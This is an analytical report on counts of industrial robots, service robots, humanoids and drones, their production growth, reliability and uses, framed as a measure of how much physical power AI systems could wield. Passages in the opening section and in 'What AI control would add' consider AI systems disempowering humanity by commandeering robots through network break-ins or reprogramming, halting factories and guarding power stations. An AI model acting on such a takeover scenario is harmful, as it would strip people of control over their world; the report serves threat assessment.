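# Robot numbers, robot production and robot dexterity as measures of the physical power of AI

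## What can a count of robots say about the physical power of AI?

A robot is a machine that moves itself or the things around it under a program's control, usually with some sensing of its surroundings. Factories have used robots for decades, but artificial intelligence developed largely separately from them, and most AI systems in 2026 run in data centres and act on the world through text, code and network connections. These systems now match or beat experts at much intellectual work, while people still do most of the physical work, such as laying cables, driving trucks, replacing failed power supplies and carrying rifles. The physical power of AI is what AI systems can do to the material world through machines they direct, without a person doing the physical work. Three rough measures of it are the number of robots and drones in the world, how fast factories make them, and what the machines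 can do with their hands.

Robot numbers, production and dexterity bear on whether AI systems could disempower humanity, meaning that people would lose the ability to decide what happens to them and to the world's resources. AI systems no cleverer than capable people might succeed if they had enough machines to run, repair and guard power stations, much as an army can hold a city whose inhabitants are no less intelligent than the soldiers. With few machines, they would depend on people for electricity, spare parts and new chips. People might then retake control, perhaps even from systems that had outwitted them for a while. Two equally intelligent AI systems could therefore pose rather different dangers, depending on what machinery exists at the time.

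It's unclear how many machines would be enough, and robot statistics leave out any people an AI could pay or persuade to act for it. But an AI's physical power depends partly on the number and quality of the machines, so it helps to know what the statistics count.

### Five kinds of machine

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, sorts robots by body shape into arms, wheeled robots, quadrupeds, humanoids and drones.

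A robotic arm is a chain of rigid links with a motor at each joint and a tool at the end, such as a gripper or a welding torch. It is usually bolted to a factory floor and repeats a programmed motion. Official statistics cover industrial robots, which are reprogrammable arms with three or more axes (independent directions of movement), so this category largely overlaps with robotic arms. Arms are the oldest and most mature of the five kinds of robot, and electronics and car makers account for most of the demand.

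Wheeled robots move over fairly flat ground. They include warehouse carts and robotic lawn mowers, but most are household vacuum cleaners. Statisticians generally class wheeled robots as service robots, which do useful work outside industrial manufacturing, for businesses or households.

Quadrupeds, or four-legged robots, can manage stairs and rubble. Buyers mostly want them for inspection, security and surveillance, where they carry a camera around and touch very little. Chinese manufacturers, led by Unitree, have undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and an entry-level model costs about $1,600.

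A humanoid is a robot with a human-like torso and arms. Most walk on two legs, but some roll on a wheeled base, and some are the size of a child, so a count of humanoids depends on which of these it includes. The shape is attractive because stairs, door handles, tools and workbenches already fit it.

Drones are flying robots, typically with four rotors. They include camera drones for holiday pictures and FPV ("first-person view") drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera and often uses only once, as a weapon. Drones can watch, carry and strike, but very few can do anything resembling manual work.

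### Stock, production and doubling time

"The number of robots" can mean two quite different things. The operational stock is the number of robots in working use at a given date. Annual production is the number that factories make in a year, and where nobody publishes that figure, installations or shipments stand in for it. One line of bookkeeping connects them:

next year's stock = this year's stock + production − retirements

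If a company has 1,000 robots, buys 300 and scraps 50, it starts the next year with 1,250.

The same sum works, roughly, for the world's industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reported in its September 2026 release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that the stock rose 9% in 2025 to 5 million, and that factories installed more than 600,000 new units during the year. The federation's release from the year before, carried by Presseportal, gave the 2024 stock as 4,664,000. Adding 600,000 to that and subtracting 5 million leaves about 260,000 retirements. Applying the 9% growth rate to the 2024 figure instead gives a new stock of 5.08 million and only 180,000 retirements, a difference due to rounding alone. The stock figure is also less certain than it looks. The federation collects data from nearly all suppliers, but it has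 to estimate how many robots are still in operation at the end of each year, because suppliers know much less about which robots customers have thrown out than about how many they sold.

The ratio of stock to annual production depends on how long a type of robot has been in production and how long each machine lasts. The stock of industrial robots equals about eight years of installations. If annual production of humanoids had quadrupled every year up to 2025, which is the recent pace, the output of 2025 would make up three quarters of all the humanoids ever built. Denain and Rivière put production of FPV drones in the war in Ukraine at over 2 million a year, but a drone that explodes on its first flight is in the stock only briefly, so 2 million are not necessarily available at any one time. The stock is the relevant number for what an AI could command on a given day, while production matters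 more for how quickly that could change.

Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. If a quantity grows by a fraction *g* each year, then after *T* years it has multiplied by (1 + *g*)^*T*. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

The stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025 (*g* = 0.09), which gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.0862, or about 8.0 years. Annual installations grew by 11%, which gives 6.6 years. A claim that "robots double every seven years" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the stock or annual installations. The two growth rates can differ much more than this. If installations stayed at 600,000 a year, with 200,000 retirements, the stock would still rise by 400,000, or 8%, in the following year.

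Denain and Rivière estimate 2025 production for all five kinds and the doubling time of annual production from 2022 to 2025. The last column below converts their doubling times back into yearly growth with the same formula.

| Kind of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time of annual production | Equivalent growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months | 300% |
| Quadrupeds | about 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
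| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months | 9% |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months | 29% |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 42 months | 22% |

Their April 2026 figure for arms is about 5% below the 600,000 installations that the federation reported in September, which is close for robot statistics. The doubling times for arms differ more, because the estimate of 98 months uses a three-year trend, while the estimate of about 80 months uses only the 11% rise in 2025, which was a good year.

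The doubling times in the table may not last, and the six months for humanoids is the least trustworthy. Denain and Rivière call the current growth in humanoids "probably anomalous" because going from a few hundred units to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. They put more weight on the trend for quadrupeds, which starts from a larger base and reflects purchases for actual jobs.

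### What the count leaves out

The production column adds up to about 50 million robots for 2025. Nearly 99% of them are drones or wheeled robots, and the wheeled ones are mostly vacuum cleaners. The total is close to useless as a measure of physical power. Even a careful count of a single kind of robot leaves out what each machine can do, how reliably it does it, who or what steers it, and who maintains it.

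Robots vary enormously in capability, even within a category, so a count can overstate what they can do. An arm on a car line may weld all day, while most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work, and their buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. A human-like body doesn't imply human-like skill, since tasks that people find effortless, like picking a sock out of a pile, are often harder for machines than algebra (Moravec's paradox). A count can also understate capability, because a better policy, the trained model that turns a robot's camera images and instructions into movements, can get more out of the same hardware. Denain and Rivière mention the company Physical Intelligence, whose robots have managed high-precision tasks with only simple grippers. A fleet could in principle become far more capable without growing, provided its motors, sensors and computers could support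 the new software.

Reliability matters because physical jobs consist of many steps. If a robot completes each step of a 100-step task 99% of the time, failures are independent, and one failure ruins the job, it finishes the whole task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 90%. A robot that can recover from mistakes, for example by picking up a part it dropped, will do better than this. Still, small failure rates per step are enough that a robot can look competent in a one-minute video and yet need a person standing by all day. If two fleets were the same size but one had 99.9% reliability per step and the other 99%, the first would be much more useful for running a power station.

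A count of robots also doesn't show who controls them. A factory arm may only replay a program that an engineer wrote years ago. Other robots are teleoperated, meaning that a person controls them from a distance, as the pilot of an FPV drone does. These machines extend what people can do, but they add to the physical power of AI only if an AI can take control of them. For some, that might require only a software update or a break-in over the network, but someone might have to rewire an arm that has no outside connection in person. The number of robots that an AI could direct is therefore smaller than the total stock, though production figures don't show by how much. That number could also change quickly while the stock stayed the same.

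Maintenance affects the number of robots through the rate at which they are retired. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of a fleet breaks down each year and nobody repairs or replaces the broken machines. The doubling-time formula then gives a halving time of ln 0.5 / ln 0.75, or about 2.4 years. A fleet that relies on human mechanics, human-made spare parts and human-run factories would shrink in this way if the humans stopped cooperating. Robots today are roughly that dependent on humans, and Denain and Rivière assume throughout their projections that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers are in charge of production. If robots could do that work for one another, they would no longer depend on humans, and production might begin to accelerate, a prospect known as an industrial explosion.

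### Workers, soldiers and robots

It is natural to compare the number of these machines with the number of people who could do the same things. Economists count the labour force, which Our World in Data's *Work and Employment* defines as everyone who is working or actively looking for work. Gresser (2024), in *Trade Fact of the Week*, used estimates from the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, to put the world total at 3.70 billion, of whom 3.51 billion had jobs. Lennon (2026) reports the agency's projection that 4.9% of the labour force, or 186 million people, will be unemployed in 2026, which implies a labour force of about 3.8 billion.

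The nearest equivalent for organised force is the number of soldiers. The CIA gives approximately 20 million active-duty military personnel worldwide in 2023. Macrotrends' *World Military Size 1985-2024*, which reproduces a World Bank series, gives 27.7 million for 2019. Much of the difference comes from how the World Bank defines military personnel. Our World in Data explains that the series includes active paramilitary forces whose training and equipment suit them to support or replace regular troops, but excludes reservists. A count of soldiers, like a count of robots, therefore depends on the definition used. It also combines very different units, since many people in uniform drive trucks, cook or keep accounts.

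The 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025 amount to one for every 760 people in the labour force and one for every four active-duty soldiers. Neither ratio shows how many people a robot could replace. The labour force includes hundreds of millions of people who work at desks, and it omits those who cook, clean and care for relatives without pay, which is physical work that would be difficult for a robot. An industrial robot may outdo several people at its one task but be unable to do any other. The comparison with soldiers is even weaker, because a robot arm bolted to the floor of a car plant can't move around. Wheeled robots can, and factories produced about 33 million of them in 2025, well above the number of active-duty soldiers worldwide, but most of them are floor cleaners.

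## How many industrial and service robots are in use?

Most published counts of factory robots, including the 5 million for the end of 2025, come from the International Federation of Robotics. Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, describes the federation as a non-profit that represents more than 3,000 organisations, including robot makers, and notes that its president is also a vice president at Teradyne Robotics. The industry presumably wants its market to look healthy, but suppliers know how many robots they have shipped. *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2022), a study by outside economists, calls the federation's data the only reliable source for comparing many countries over a long period.

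### Where the industrial robots are

Factories installed 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to Popa, and 354,000 of them (59%) went to China. The United States came second with almost 38,500, up 12% from the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The United States overtook Japan, where installations fell 19% to 36,219. South Korea installed 30,000 and Germany fewer than 25,000, down 8%.

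China accounts for nearly all of the recent growth in installations. *World Robotics 2025*, the federation's statistical yearbook, reports 542,076 installations in 2024, including 295,045 in China (Müller, 2025). Installations in the rest of the world rose by less than 1%, from about 247,000 in 2024 to 249,000 in 2025. China's share of the robots in use is smaller, because these include machines from years when other countries bought a larger share. At the end of 2024 China had 2.03 million industrial robots, or 43% of the total, against 821,000 in Europe, 542,000 in the Americas and 451,000 in Japan. An AI limited to machines in Europe and the Americas would therefore have had access to fewer than 1.4 million robots.

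Factory workers still far outnumber robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) put the world average in November at 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66, with South Korea far ahead at 1,066. The federation described 152 as a new high, yet Müller had given 177 for 2024. Since the number of robots rose in between, the lower figure probably reflects a revised count of employees rather than a real fall in robot density.

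### How the federation estimates the stock

The federation estimates the number of robots in use by adding up those that suppliers installed or shipped over the last 12 years. Müller explains that the federation assumes every robot works for exactly 12 years and then leaves service immediately. Japan is an exception, because its national association calculates its own stock.

The published installation figures from 2014 to 2025 add up to about 5.1 million, which is consistent with a rounded stock of 5 million. A stock of 5.1 million puts retirements in 2025 near 180,000, the lower end of the earlier range. That is about 4% of the previous year's stock. The rate is low because factories bought far fewer robots 12 years ago, regardless of the machines' condition.

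The evidence for the 12-year average service life comes from a pilot study of major manufacturers in 2000, which suggested that 12 years was cautious and the true average might be closer to 15. Since then, cheap robots have become more common, and Müller expects those to last less than five years. Germany lets car makers write off a robot over five years, but a robot can keep working long after it is fully written off, so tax rules don't establish how long robots last.

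Changing the service life changes the total as follows:

| Assumed service life | Industrial robots in use, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| 5 years | about 2.8 million |
| 10 years | about 4.7 million |
| 12 years (the federation's assumption) | about 5.1 million |
| 15 years | about 5.6 million |

The last row is the roughest estimate because it rests on an assumption of slightly under 200,000 installations a year from 2011 to 2013. The first row is an extreme case in which every robot, including heavy welding arms, wears out as fast as the cheapest models.

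Economists usually prefer gradual depreciation, in which a fixed share of the stock disappears each year:

*R*ₜ = (1 − δ) *R*ₜ₋₁ + *I*ₜ

Here *R*ₜ is the stock at the end of year *t*, *I*ₜ is the number of robots installed during that year, and δ is the share lost to depreciation. Jurkat and colleagues compared rates of 5%, 10% and 15% and found that 5% came closest to the federation's own series. From the federation's figure of 3.5 million robots at the end of 2021, the formula gives about 4.9 million at the end of 2025 with 5% depreciation, 4.2 million with 10% and 3.6 million with 15%.

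A range of 4 to 5.6 million seems reasonable to me only if "robot" keeps its narrow official meaning.

The official count leaves out automated storage systems in warehouses and machines built for one job, such as the equipment that places components on circuit boards. Jurkat and colleagues point out that it also leaves out robots that a company builds for its own use. A small tabletop arm and a machine that lifts car bodies each count as one unit.

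### How good the forecasts have been

The International Federation of Robotics expects installations to rise to 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Its earlier forecasts give some idea of how reliable these are. The federation's *World Robotics 2022* (2022) reported that installations had jumped by 31% in a year and forecast further growth. A year later, its *World Robotics 2023 Report* (2023) forecast that installations worldwide would reach 600,000 in 2024. Müller was more cautious and forecast 575,000 for 2025.

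| Forecast made in | Year forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2023 | 614,000 | 541,000 | −12% |
| 2022 | 2024 | 653,000 | 542,000 | −17% |
| 2022 | 2025 | 690,000 | 603,000 | −13% |
| 2023 | 2024 | 600,000 | 542,000 | −10% |
| 2025 | 2025 | 575,000 | 603,000 | +5% |

The forecasts from 2022 and 2023 were too high because installations stayed flat for two years. The forecast from 2025 was made well into the year but was still too low, mostly because of China. Müller thought growth of around 10% was achievable there, but actual growth was 20%, a difference of about 29,000 robots.

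Five comparisons are too few to establish a bias, and three of them come from a single set of forecasts. Still, the 2022 forecast for 2025 was 13% too high, and the 2029 forecast was also made three years ahead. If it is too high by the same proportion, installations in 2029 will be about 700,000. Even if the federation is right and installations grow steadily to 806,000 in 2029, the stock under the 12-year rule would be only about 6.8 million at the end of that year, a third more than in 2025. These forecasts are of demand for roughly the kind of robot that factories buy today, so they are a poor guide to how many the world could build if robots suddenly became much more useful.

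### Service robots

Service robots sell in far larger numbers, but the statistics on them are worse. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a reprint of a federation release, puts sales of professional service robots at almost 250,000 in 2025, up 24%. Of these, 117,500 were for transport and logistics, mostly vehicles that carry goods around warehouses, factories and hospitals. Hospitality robots were the second-largest category and cleaning robots the third. About 7,000 were full-size humanoids. Suppliers also sold 8,400 surgical robots, which the federation counts separately as medical robots.

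The federation bases these figures on a sample of 238 suppliers and doesn't scale them up to the whole industry. The International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) listed 944 known producers, though many had no products on the market yet. True sales are therefore probably higher than 250,000, by an unknown amount.

The sample also changes from year to year, which can make comparisons misleading. The International Federation of Robotics reported sales of 19 million consumer robots for 2021. In *World Robotics 2023* (2023), it reported 5 million for 2022 and described this as a fall of 12%. A fall from 19 million to 5 million would be about three quarters, so the two totals must come from different sets of companies. The federation strongly discourages comparing one year's survey with another's.

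For 2025 it reports almost 34.2 million consumer robots, up 37%. Denain and Rivière's figure for wheeled robots of all kinds is 33 million. A partial sample of consumer robots should be smaller than a full count that also includes warehouse vehicles, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong, or the definitions differ more than is clear from their names.

Neither figure counts the robots in use. If household robots last four years and production grew by 22% a year, as Denain and Rivière's trend implies, about 100 million wheeled robots were in use at the end of 2025. If they last three years, the total was about 80 million. These lifespans are guesses, but tens of millions of the robots are clearly in use.

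### Warehouse fleets and driverless taxis

Some of the largest fleets belong to companies that build or convert their own robots, which sales statistics can easily miss. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. That is more than eight times the number of transport and logistics robots that the federation reported sold worldwide in 2025, although the million may include robots that Amazon has since retired. Most of Amazon's robots carry shelves or parcels across floors that the company has laid out for them.

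The federation's statistics exclude driverless taxis because it doesn't class autonomous cars as robots. Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 2,500 of them in November 2025, and the number has probably grown since. Its fleet was much smaller than Amazon's robot fleet, but each car weighs around two tonnes and can travel on public roads among people, so a count understates the fleet's importance. It is also one of the few large fleets in which AI already does most of the steering.

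### What AI control would add

Most industrial robots repeat a fixed program, but the official definition requires that a user can change a robot's motions without physically altering it. An AI with access to the controller could therefore, in principle, reprogram the robot. It could do this for thousands of arms at once and test each program in simulation first. With cameras and a suitable policy, an arm could also pick up parts that lie in a different position each time, which a fixed program would miss. Handling was the most common use of industrial robots in 2022, at 48% of installations, so many robots might benefit from this ability.

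Software can't change what a robot arm is holding or what lies within its reach. A welding robot has a torch at the end of its arm, and someone must fit a gripper before it can pick anything up. Someone also has to bring it parts, fix them in place and take the finished work away. The equipment around a robot is expensive. *Top Five Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) gives the federation's estimate that industrial robot installations have a market value of $16.7 billion. If that figure covers the 542,000 robots installed in 2024, the average robot cost about $31,000. Jurkat and colleagues report the federation's view that the robot is only about a third of the cost of a complete system, so the computers, software and other equipment around it would cost roughly another $60,000.

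Specialist firms called system integrators put robot systems together, and Müller writes that these firms are quite often the bottleneck in adopting robots. AI could take over much of their design and programming work, but it would still need people, or much more capable robots, to move the machines, run the cables and fit the new tools.

Mobile robots have a different weakness. An AI could send a warehouse fleet along better routes or to a different part of the building, but most of these vehicles have no arm. The International Federation of Robotics noted in 2023 that in everyday indoor settings a person typically still loads the robot or clears things away. People also clean the edges that floor-cleaning robots can't reach. An AI controlling a household vacuum cleaner might map a home or film its occupants, but it couldn't use the robot to open the front door.

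Controlling such machines would still give an AI some power, because stopping a machine takes much less skill than using it for something new. An AI that could switch off the robot arms in a car plant could halt production without any dexterity. To keep the plant running without its workers, it would need machines that can clear jams, replace worn gearboxes and bring in parts, and very few of the robots in these statistics can do any of that.

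## How many humanoid robots are made, and what are they used for?

Companies sell humanoids on the promise that the robots will eventually do the loading, carrying and clearing up now done by people rather than fixed robot arms, but until recently these companies built very few. *Humanoid Robot Production Surged Tenfold in 2025, But Commercial Deployments Remain Limited* (Wang, 2026) cites an estimate by the market research firm Interact Analysis that factories worldwide produced fewer than 2,000 humanoids in 2024 and more than 20,000 in 2025. Growth has continued in 2026, when another research firm, Counterpoint, counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

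### What the makers promised and what they delivered

Two Chinese companies account for most of this growth. AgiBot, in Shanghai, makes full-size and half-size humanoids and some that roll on wheels. Unitree, the quadruped maker from Hangzhou, mostly sells a small two-legged humanoid called the G1. A third Chinese company, UBTECH, sells a full-size model, the Walker S, to car and electronics factories. The best-known American makers are Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla, whose robot is called Optimus.

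AgiBot has sped up the most. Koetsier's *Agibot Shipped A Staggering 5,000 Humanoid Robots In The Last 3 Months* reported that the company took two years to ship its first 1,000 robots, another year to reach 5,000, and three months to ship 5,000 more. AgiBot claimed to have built 20,000 by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Unitree claimed about 18,000 by 12 August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). The two totals aren't quite comparable, because Unitree's excludes wheeled robots and AgiBot's probably includes them.

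The table below compares deliveries with targets. Aichi Prefecture (2026), a Japanese regional government, collected most of the targets and the 2025 figures for the Chinese firms, which come from company filings and announcements. The 2026 figures are approximate because they combine the half-year shipments in Counterpoint Research (2026) with third-quarter market shares from the same firm. Fortune (2026) gives the consultancy Omdia's estimate for Tesla and Figure. Figure's target comes from the blog Live in the Future, and both Agility figures come from Denain and Rivière.

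| Maker | Delivered in 2025 | First nine months of 2026 | Announced target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,168 | about 14,300 | more than 10,000 in 2026 |
| Unitree | 5,511 | about 11,200 | 10,000 to 20,000 in 2026 |
| UBTECH | 1,079 | about 4,100 | 5,000 Walker S robots in 2026 |
| Tesla | a few hundred at most | no figure | several thousand in 2025, 100,000 in 2026 |
| Figure | a few hundred at most | no figure | 12,000 a year |
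| Agility | 150 to 500 (current yearly rate) | no figure | 10,000 a year |

AgiBot has already passed its target for the year, and Unitree has passed the lower end of its target range. UBTECH might still miss its target, because about three quarters of its 2026 shipments came in the third quarter, when it launched a line of robots, separate from the Walker S, that greet and talk to visitors.

The American companies have fallen far short. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Tesla had missed its 2025 target, that it planned public sales for the end of 2027, and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, had warned the rollout would be "agonizingly slow". Part of the gap is due to what each company is trying to sell. Tesla is testing Optimus on work in its own factories, whereas Unitree can sell a G1 to a university laboratory even if the robot can't do a job. Wang attributes China's rapid expansion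 mainly to government support.

Factory capacity is a poor guide to output in either country. UBTECH could build more than 6,000 robots a year by the end of 2025, about six times what it sold that year. Unitree plans a factory that could make 75,000 humanoids a year and expects construction to take two years.

### Why the counts disagree

Published totals for 2025 range from 7,000 to more than 20,000 humanoid robots, mostly because some counts exclude small models. The International Federation of Robotics counted only models taller than 140 cm and reached 7,000. It doesn't require legs but leaves out consumer and military models, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). The research firm IDC counted about 18,000 shipped robots of all sizes. Only 1,300 of the 5,200 it attributed to AgiBot were full-size, according to CGTN (2026). Unitree's G1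 is also a small model, so the federation's height rule excludes much of the output of AgiBot and Unitree, the two largest makers.

Whether robots are counted when they are built, shipped or sold matters less. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sales, according to its listing prospectus, as reported in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). The highest count is about 10% above the lowest. Counting only sales to outside customers can make more difference for companies that use their own robots. Morgan Stanley's forecasts for China follow this rule and omit prototypes, trials and internal use, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Under that rule, an Optimus working in a Tesla factory wouldn't count.

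Some of the disagreement is due to error. Omdia's early estimate for Unitree in 2025, which CGTN (2026) reported in January, was 4,200, 24% below the number in the prospectus, so Omdia's world total of just over 13,000 is probably too low. Denain and Rivière's estimate of 16,000 matches the one in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. The most likely range for humanoids of all sizes seems to be 16,000 to 18,000.

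Five counts are available for the first half of 2026. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports figures from Smart Analytics Global, a market research firm, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports figures from IDC. The two highest totals come from Chinese industry bodies, the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (ChinaTechNews, 2026) and a group called the Committee of 100 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026).

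| Count for January to June 2026 | Total | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint | more than 22,000 | 9,700 | more than 7,000 | about 5,300 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,400 |
| Scene Application Alliance | more than 30,000 (Chinese makers only) | not given | not given | not given |
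| Committee of 100 | more than 40,000 (China only) | not given | not given | not given |

IDC's total is higher than the other two research firms' because it counts more than twice as many robots from smaller makers. Its figure for Unitree is the lowest of the three. IDC may count more robots from smaller makers because it includes more of the small, cheap humanoids that Chinese companies have begun to sell online to households. IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) describes IDC's first count of such sales.

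Unitree's announcements suggest that IDC's figure for the company is too low. If Unitree had built 18,000 humanoids by mid-August, fewer than 2,000 of them before 2025, it built roughly 10,000 in the first seven and a half months of 2026. At an even pace, it would have built about 8,000 of those by the end of June. Some may still have been in a warehouse, but Counterpoint's figure of 7,000 fits the announcements better than IDC's 5,000.

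The figure of 40,000 is hard to believe. By August and September, AgiBot and Unitree together had built about 38,000 humanoids in their entire history. For China to ship 40,000 in six months, its other manufacturers would have had to ship over 23,000. China has more than 140 humanoid companies, but Counterpoint found only about 5,300 shipments from all other makers worldwide combined. 廖 points out that the Committee of 100 didn't disclose how it counted. It may have included machines that others wouldn't call humanoids. A total between 19,000 and 25,000 has much better support.

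Counterpoint's figures for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026, plus the few thousand robots from earlier years, add up to somewhat fewer than 60,000 humanoids. That is the most that could have been in use at the end of September 2026, or about one for every 90 industrial robots. The number actually in use is lower by however many were broken or in storage.

Counterpoint forecast just over 50,000 shipments for the whole of 2026, and Smart Analytics Global forecast nearly 60,000. If shipments in the fourth quarter match those in the third, Counterpoint's count for the year will be about 54,000. To reach Bank of America's forecast of 90,000, companies would have to ship 52,000 in the last three months. In August, TrendForce's *Humanoid Robot Market Bulletin* (2026) projected that Chinese output would exceed 100,000. That now looks very unlikely unless TrendForce counts far more machines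 than Counterpoint does.

### China's share

Estimates of China's share of the humanoid market range from about 78% to 97%, mainly because some count the robots made by Chinese companies and others count the robots delivered to customers in China. IDC found that Chinese companies made 95% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, while customers in China received 77.9% of them. Smart Analytics Global's equivalent figures are 97% and 85%. Chinese companies therefore make nearly all of the robots and export perhaps a tenth to a fifth of them.

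The counts agree fairly well on companies outside China, so nearly all of the uncertainty is about Chinese production. These companies account for 3% of Smart Analytics Global's total and 5% of IDC's, or between 600 and 1,250 robots in half a year.

Exporting humanoid robots to the United States may become harder. TechRepublic reports that new American rules generally stop new foreign-made models from getting the radio approval that importers need, though models already approved can stay on sale. If the rules hold, American buyers will depend more on domestic companies that have so far built a few hundred robots a year.

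### Prices

IDC's average price fell from about $37,000 in the first half of 2025 to just under $30,000 a year later, according to Koetsier. But CGTN's report of IDC's figures for the whole of 2025, about 18,000 robots and $440 million in revenue, implies an average of only $24,000. Unless IDC has revised its data, the average price dropped to around $20,000 in the second half of 2025 and then rose by half. Robots probably didn't become more expensive, since a larger share of full-size models would be enough to raise the average.

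Humanoid prices vary widely, and the cheap models are still mostly different products from those intended for factory work. Unitree's small R1 costs 39,900 yuan (about $6,000), according to Mizuho Bank's *China Business Quarterly* (2026). Koetsier has covered a still cheaper model at $3,555, which he called slow and basic. The company Feather sells one for $29,990. UBTECH earned about 820 million yuan from 1,079 full-size robots and related services in 2025, or roughly $110,000 per robot.

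### Who buys humanoids

Most buyers study their humanoids, show them to audiences or use them to produce training data. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of deployments in 2025. By IDC's count, performances, government data-collection centres, and research and education took 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8% in 2025. At data-collection centres, staff typically guide robots through tasks so that developers can train policies on the recordings. Schools, including some primary schools, have also started buying humanoids.

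Counterpoint's breakdown for the same six months is similar. Entertainment, research and data production together accounted for more than 60% of shipments, guiding and other services for about 19%, manufacturing for 13% and warehouses for 5%. Many of the entertainment robots are rentals. AgiBot's half-size X2, for example, is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for events.

Smart Analytics Global puts "industrial and commercial" uses at more than 70% of shipments, whereas factories, warehouses and services add up to only 37% in Counterpoint's data. The two can agree only if "commercial" also covers uses such as paid performances and advertising a shop. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence that humanoids have started doing industrial work.

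Parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). According to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026), AgiBot says that more than 300 of its robots have performed and led educational tours at the Chimelong Spaceship theme park in southern China since late September, and that 100 of its robots work as shopping guides in ASDA supermarkets for more than 10 hours a day. Such long hours suggest that the hardware is fairly durable, but a shopping guide mainly has to walk and talk.

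Pharmacies run by Galbot and the Chinese delivery company Meituan are a better example of physical work. Each shop stocks more than 5,000 products, which one two-armed wheeled robot manages, according to Mizuho Bank. Ten shops were open in Beijing in August 2025, with 100 planned nationwide, and the project has since moved from trial to regular operation. The job suits a robot unusually well because the shelves don't move and most medicine comes in small boxes.

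### Results from factories

Factory fleets are still small. Susanne Bieller, the general secretary of the International Federation of Robotics, told Reuters in September 2026 that carmakers were running trials with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants". She also said many of the humanoids sold in 2025 weren't doing productive work, and that buyers included research institutions and companies that wanted training data. The federation's release, which LiveNews.co.nz reprinted, describes the 7,000 robots it counts as intended for uses beyond research and entertainment, but intended use doesn't show how buyers actually used them.

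Few companies publish the data needed to judge how useful their robots are: output per hour compared with a person, failures per shift, and the share of time under teleoperation. Figure, a partial exception, released its own figures in November 2025 for its robots at a BMW plant in South Carolina. It said they had run for more than 1,250 hours, roughly what one full-time employee works in eight months, and had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding. That is about 72 parts an hour on a single task. Figure also said the forearm was the part that failed most often.

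AgiBot claims that its wheeled G2 robot tests tablets at a factory in Nanchang and keeps up with the production line. Gasgoo's account mentions audio and connection tests but omits the error rate and how often staff step in. Mizuho Bank writes that Leju's humanoids have made production lines more efficient at several Chinese companies, but gives no figures.

TrendForce reports that a Xiaomi robot had a 98% success rate on screw-fastening tasks in a car factory, which means one failure in 50. If the robot attempted one screw a minute, somebody would have to fix a mistake about every 50 minutes, unless the robot could notice and correct it. On a line where each delay holds up the next station, these failures could cost more than the robot saves.

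Robots are also slow. Epoch AI says they are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people at handling tasks, though a robot can make up for this by working 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot at a third of human speed would do a little under seven hours of human work, close to a normal shift, while one at a tenth of human speed would do two hours. Breakdowns would lower both figures, and Wang lists poor hardware endurance among the main technical obstacles.

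People also do some of the robots' work remotely. The federation's release says that current uses often require teleoperation, and Wang expects most deployments in the near term to be semi-autonomous, with a person or fixed rules taking over for certain tasks. Nobody appears to publish a reliable figure for the share of working hours in which a person is in control. A teleoperated humanoid can still be valuable, for example where the work is dangerous or the operator lives somewhere with lower wages. But an AI that took control of the robot would not gain the operator's skill.

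### Shipments and useful work

Interact Analysis estimates that only about 10% of the humanoids built in 2025, or about 2,000, went into real-world applications, and most of these were small trials. Subsidies, strategic investments and ties between suppliers and customers drove many of them. A car company that owns part of a robot maker may buy its robots even if the robots work more slowly than human staff. An order from a company with no such ties would be much stronger evidence that the robots pay for themselves, especially if it were a second order after a year of use.

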